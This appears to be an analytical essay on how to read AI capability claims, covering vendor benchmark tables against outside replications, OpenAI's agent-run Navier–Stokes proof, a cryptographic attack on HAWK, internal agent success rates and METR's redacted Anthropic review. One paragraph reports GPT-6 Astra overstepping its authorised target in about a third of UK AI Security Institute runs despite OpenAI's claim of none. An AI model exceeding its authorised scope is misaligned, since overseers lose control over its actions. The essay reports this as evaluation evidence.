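Google probably measured the 77.9% with single attempts. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* notes for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, set single attempts as the default and take most rivals' scores from the rivals' own reports. A table built this way compares scores that different companies produced under different conditions. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) counts 19 rows in Google's table for Argon, with Argon alone in first place on 13. It also finds that Google ran Argon's test itself on ten. These totals are approximate, because a machine runs that site and the news site Mashable counted 18 results.

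Outsiders have repeated a few of OpenAI's and Google's tests.

| Test and model | Developer's result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, GPT-6.2 Astra | Highest score, 9 points above GPT-6 Astra | Highest score |
| Vals Index, Gemini 4 Argon | First place | First place, with 68.9 against 67.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 63% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports an outside result that supports OpenAI's claim to the top score on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research done with an agent's tools. The same article ranks Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra overall, the reverse of their order on Agents' Last Exam, so both companies can truthfully publish a table with their own model on top. Argon also ranks first on the Vals Index, which covers finance, law, tax and coding,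 but Google left Argon's closest rival, Sonnet 5.5, off its chart.

The two results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover, are 99.9% and 63%. The lower one comes, according to noze, from the people who score the test. Luck alone can't explain the 37-point gap, and the most likely cause is a different scaffold or budget. Until someone identifies the cause, 63% is the safer guide to what another user would get.

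OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test of staying within scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. In the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra overstepped in about a third of runs. OpenAI has since added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to a perfect score on any other test.

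Even a careful outside test may involve a different model from the one on sale. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If that is right, those testers used a slightly different version from the one that produced the published scores.

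In August, Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot that offers one promising way to keep developers from training on an evaluator's questions. The evaluator tests the model without revealing the questions to the company or seeing the model's weights.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A demonstration is a single result, often a spectacular one, published without a measure of how often the agent would achieve it. For example, on September 8, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. The proof settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

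*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's staff chose the problem. On September 1, they heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few others. Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity. That made Navier–Stokes look the most promising, so OpenAI moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems.

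The staff also steered the work. They asked separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove that the equations always have well-behaved solutions, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a better-trained version of the model partway through. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof, with about 10,000 agents working at once, had received such help. The follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so the staff mostly decided where to look and what to share. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, which seems about right.

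The proof arrived 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the official problem, but that is far less work than checking the proof.

OpenAI disclosed more about its unsuccessful work than developers usually do in demonstrations. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion (43%) on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

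Solving one of the six open Millennium problems does not imply a one-in-six success rate, because OpenAI took agents off the other five before the agents had a full chance to solve them. The totals also don't show how many Navier–Stokes groups made no progress.

The rumour, about work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, also complicates the result because it suggested that such problems were within reach. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denies seeing their work, though Scientific American reports that the company's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. The dispute is about credit and doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. But a team that hadn't heard the rumour might have spent its money on a different problem.

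### One researcher and a signature scheme

Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK was much smaller. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that a quantum computer could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64.

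An attack of this kind is usually easier to check than to find. Cryptographers can try it on a small version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the key, then check mathematically how the work grows for full-size keys. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. This is strong evidence that the attack works, because they had every reason to look for a flaw in it.

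The figures of 60 hours, $100,000 and one researcher don't show who picked HAWK, which ideas came from the researcher, or how many other schemes the model tried to break. If it had failed on nine others at $100,000 each, the one success would have cost $1 million.

Other demonstrations are vaguer about how much humans helped. Anthropic announced in June that a model trained by Mythos 5 with "only high-level human input" had outperformed one published in the journal *Science*. That phrase could mean two sentences of instruction or a daily meeting with an expert.

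### Why a checker matters so much

Both results come from fields where people can recognise a correct answer much more easily than they can find one. Suppose an agent solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 99.4\%$$

An agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task will produce about five correct answers in 100 attempts. If a program can pick out a correct answer, the agent and the program together are very reliable. Without such a program, picking an answer at random gives a 5% chance of being right, the same as a single attempt.

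The checker also has to be fast. If an expert needs 15 minutes to check each answer, 100 answers take 25 hours, and the expert might have solved the problem alone in that time. The checker must be reliable too, especially when correct answers are rare. The table assumes a checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Share of accepted answers that are correct, if 5% of attempts succeed | Share correct, if 0.1% succeed |
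|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 1% |

A checker that wrongly accepts one answer in 100 is adequate for the easier problem but nearly useless for the harder one. This is why Lean matters so much for a problem like Navier–Stokes, where almost every attempt may fail. Programming tests are a weaker check because agents can pass them with code that a maintainer would reject. Legal briefs have no comparable automatic check.

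The 99.4% also depends on the attempts being independent, which they seldom are. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench in one attempt. If every attempt at every task had had that chance of success, the model would have solved 96% within four attempts, but it solved only 68.7%. Some tasks were evidently too hard for it, and trying again didn't help. OpenAI sensibly pushed different groups of agents toward different approaches, which made them less likely to fail in the same way.

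### What one success can show

A checked proof establishes that a system could solve the problem once, with the computing power and human direction it had. This is strong evidence of ability, and it refutes the claim that AI could not do such work.

A single published success shows that an agent solved one problem, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent would solve the next. If 20 teams each try one problem with an agent that has a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one team will have a success to announce. Readers who see only the announcement can't tell that agent from one that nearly always succeeds.

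The system in a demonstration may also be unavailable to the public. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents ran on an internal model that was still in training. A released version may perform differently from the one demonstrated. Google earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with one version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and released a variation of it. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the released version got a grade-school word problem wrong.

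To turn demonstrations into a success rate, a developer would have to publish its list of problems before starting, give each the same budget and report every outcome. OpenAI came fairly close to doing this with its list of Millennium problems, but after the Euler result it had good reason to abandon the other five.

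## Success rates on real work inside AI companies

An AI company's logs of what its employees ask agents to do include the requests that went badly, so they are a fuller record than its announcements of solved problems, which can leave out failures. OpenAI published success rates from such logs in September and November, and Google published comparable figures with Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic let METR study its internal data but blocked publication of much of the evidence.

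At OpenAI, agents working alone still fail more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is a much higher failure rate than time horizons measured on benchmarks suggest, and people disagree about why.

### How a work log becomes a success rate

Unlike benchmark tasks, researchers' requests don't come with a scoring program, and often nobody writes down whether the result was any good. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to examine sessions and judge how the tasks turned out. The classifier also estimates how long a person would have needed and records interventions, the points at which someone corrected or redirected the agent.

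OpenAI's September charts left out every task with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 30 were uncertain, the charts would show a success rate of 57% (40 of 70), while the real rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The real rate would probably be in the lower part of that range, because uncertain outcomes are more common in tasks that require judgment, where agents do worse.

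Errors in the time estimates can also inflate the agents' success rate on long jobs by mixing in easier, short ones. Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 short jobs and 100 long ones, and the classifier labels 5% of the short jobs as long. Even if it labels every long job correctly, a third of the jobs it labels long are really short.

### What OpenAI found

In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. OpenAI's second report, from November, gives the rate of success without intervention. These measures can give very different impressions of the same work. If an agent completes 30 of 100 tasks alone and another 35 after a correction, it has succeeded at 65 tasks, more than half of them with help, but its unaided success rate is 30%.

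| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison. The March and October results can therefore be compared with each other, but not with the September charts.

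OpenAI claims to have built an "automated research intern." Such a system can handle some tasks that take a researcher days but, based on the 35% figure, still fail when left alone at most jobs that take a person one working day.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, 29% of tasks building software environments, and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. Differences in task length may explain some of this variation. But the two low figures are for programming, where agents do best on benchmarks, so a strong programming score is a poor predictor of how an agent will do on a particular company's systems.

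OpenAI also interviewed ten researchers, who complained about the agents' poor code and faulty analysis. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that they criticised the agents' research judgment. It reports that they credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but gave Codex some of the credit for key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

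Mistakes can also surface after a task looks finished. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A classifier might well have counted those three as successes on October 6.

Still, OpenAI's researchers evidently value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to frontier agents for three months, though the question was hypothetical. That preference is easier to understand if a failed attempt wastes little and a short correction often rescues it.

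### Why the rise is hard to interpret

The unaided success rate doubled in seven months. Some of that increase probably reflects rapid progress, since outside tests also show large gains over the period, but several other things changed at the same time.

The most important reason the overall success rate could rise without any improvement in the agents is a change in which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI's September report describes a notable increase in monitoring work between January and August, and agents later did best on monitoring. For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring and model-serving code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%, an increase in monitoring from 20% to 40% of the tasks would raise the overall rate from 36% to 47%.

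However, a change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole rise. In this two-task example, monitoring would have to grow from none of the work to 39% of it to raise the average from 25% to 46%. OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which would have lowered success rates. Together, these changes could have raised or lowered the average.

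Researchers may also have been watching their agents less closely. According to The Rundown AI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in the period the November report covers. A researcher who spent all eight hours of a workday supervising them would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent time. A task doesn't count as an unaided success if the researcher corrected the agent, even if the agent would have noticed the problem by itself. Busier supervisors interrupt less, so the unaided rate could rise for that reason alone.

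The median researcher's daily AI use also rose, from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. OpenAI attributes the increase to factors including more activity, more expensive models and changes to scaffolds. Part of the gain in success rates may therefore have come from using more computing power on each task. That gain is real for OpenAI, but customers with smaller budgets may not see it.

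Classifier errors are a less likely explanation, at least if the classifier was equally strict in both months. In March it marked only 13% of the longest tasks as successful, so even if all of those tasks had really failed, it would have accepted only 13% of failures. However, a newer model's failures may be more convincing than an older one's, so the classifier could have missed more of them in October.

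### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Anthropic has published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It is not a success rate, because a company could reach 26% by giving a quarter of its work to an agent that nearly always succeeds or far more to one that often fails.

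METR had much better access to Anthropic than the public did. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

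In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

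Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but no comparison group did the same research without AI.

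Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions, disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have resolved the uncertainty.

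Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for access. Naam calls them irresponsible, arguing that the public needs this information to judge where AI is heading.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check either judgment because METR used a private version of the risk report.

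No published figure shows how often Claude finishes the work that Anthropic's staff give it. Faster progress on benchmarks makes higher success rates likely, but a company's agents can still fail at half of their tasks even when its models are improving twice as fast as before.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

OpenAI's and Google's figures are more useful for this purpose because they can be converted into time horizons. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The two figures can't be used to rank the companies, because their employees delegate different work.

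METR's logistic formula gives a rough check on the OpenAI figure. The midpoints of the two time bands on a logarithmic scale are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A curve with a 46% success rate at the first midpoint and 35% at the second has a steepness of 0.66, which gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives a steepness of 1.0.

| Rough horizon inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
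|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

Naam's benchmark-based estimates, which use the Epoch Capabilities Index, are roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models and six hours for Google's. These are 33 and 41 times the internal figures, respectively.

An agent that is 80% reliable on a day's work is a very different tool from one that is 80% reliable on 15 minutes' work. But the exact ratio deserves little weight, because both OpenAI success rates in the rough calculation are below 50% and the 80% horizon is extrapolated far beyond them. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. At 37%, it would be just under 10 minutes.

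Naam also argues that internal horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmark horizons. The table supports this mainly at 80% success. A benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows almost fourfold in seven months. If METR's 50% and 80% horizons both grew at that pace, they outgrew OpenAI's by a factor of about three at 80% and about 1.5 at 50%. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon doubled in about five months, just outside METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. So OpenAI's agents got much better at jobs they used to fail, but hardly more dependable on short ones. That conclusion depends on the same fragile curves, and on a mix of tasks that changed between March and October.

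### Testing the objections

Naam's article lists three objections to the comparison, including that the Epoch index may not be the right measure. That worry is reasonable because METR's January suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and estimates for newer models have to extrapolate from an older relationship.

However, a gap remains without the index. METR measured 80% horizons of 25 minutes for GPT-5 and about 1.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Both are longer than the 16 minutes that Naam calculates for OpenAI's agents in late 2026, although those agents ran on stronger models. A better index might shrink the factor of 33 considerably, but it would not eliminate the gap.

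Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. This hardly affects the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam compares each company's internal record with an estimate for its own models. It matters more for the article's second comparison, which uses the estimated benchmark frontier on September 1, a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam gives this as 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. The OpenAI ratio implies an estimate of about 12 minutes, lower than the 16 minutes used above. Both ratios are poor evidence about the gap between tests and real work. They are about four times as large as 33 and 41, apparently mainly because they compare one company's internal record with a stronger model's test scores.

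Anthropic's agents might nevertheless do much better on real jobs than OpenAI's or Google's. Naam can't rule that out, because Anthropic has not released comparable data.

Impossible tasks could make a larger difference. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or fix an experiment that can't work. If such tasks are equally common in both time bands, removing them from OpenAI's October figures and repeating the rough calculation gives these results.

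| Share of tasks that nobody could do | Success on the rest, 2 to 4 hours | Success on the rest, 4 to 8 hours | 80% horizon | Benchmark estimate is longer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 35% | 16 minutes | 33 times |
| 15% | 54% | 41% | 34 minutes | 16 times |
| 30% | 66% | 50% | 78 minutes | 7 times |

If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the gap would be half as large, and even at 30% a sevenfold difference would remain. Nobody has published the actual share of impossible tasks. It can't be above 21% for monitoring, because agents succeeded 79% of the time, but it could be much higher for ambitious research work.

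A fourth explanation, which may matter as much as the others, is that METR and OpenAI may base task lengths on people with different levels of experience. METR uses the times of newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. OpenAI describes its bands only as the time a human would take. If its classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the company's systems, a two-hour task at OpenAI might count as a 10-to-36-hour task in METR's units. That could reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. If a moderate share of the tasks were also impossible, the gap could almost disappear.

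This would reconcile the two sets of numbers, but the agents would be no more useful to OpenAI. For a manager whose team knows its own code, OpenAI's 46% is a better guide than METR's chart to how agents perform on jobs that take that team two hours.

### Costlier tasks

METR has its own evidence that the choice of tasks contributes to the gap. Kinniment and colleagues found that models' performance on METR's costlier tasks is closer to the figures OpenAI reports from its own work. Similar results therefore appear in tests that an outside organisation designed and scored, so the low success rates are not just a peculiarity of OpenAI's logs or classifier.

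Agents may succeed less often on expensive tasks because those tasks are also longer, messier or slower to give feedback, rather than because of the cost itself. Either way, evaluators on a limited budget will tend to collect cheap tasks, so even a large suite can contain too few of the tasks that agents struggle with, while researchers at an AI company don't have this constraint when they decide what to delegate.

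OpenAI said its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America, which was relaying MIT Technology Review. Naam says this gap shows that charts like METR's greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. The finding on costlier tasks supports a narrower criticism, that success on cheap, clean tasks doesn't carry over well to expensive ones. That drop can appear within METR's own suite, and the chart can still be a good record of progress on the tasks it covers.

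### The missing expert

None of these companies' figures include a success rate for human experts. Nobody has published how often human experts succeed, under the same rules, at the tasks that OpenAI's or Google's agents attempted. The estimate of two to four hours comes from a classifier, and no person had to finish the task in that time.

A fair test would draw 100 tasks at random from the four-to-eight-hour range. Researchers who had not made the original requests would receive exactly what the agents received and could not ask the requester for clarification. The same classifier would score their work with no indication of who had done it, and a human panel would check a sample of the scores. At six hours per task, the work would take about 600 hours, or roughly a quarter of the human time behind METR's original paper.

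If the experts completed 90 of the 100 tasks, a success rate of 35% would show that agents were far behind. If they completed only 45, many of the requests would probably be too vague or impossible, and the agents would be closer to human performance than the 35% suggests. The experts' working times would also show whether the classifier's hours resemble METR's.
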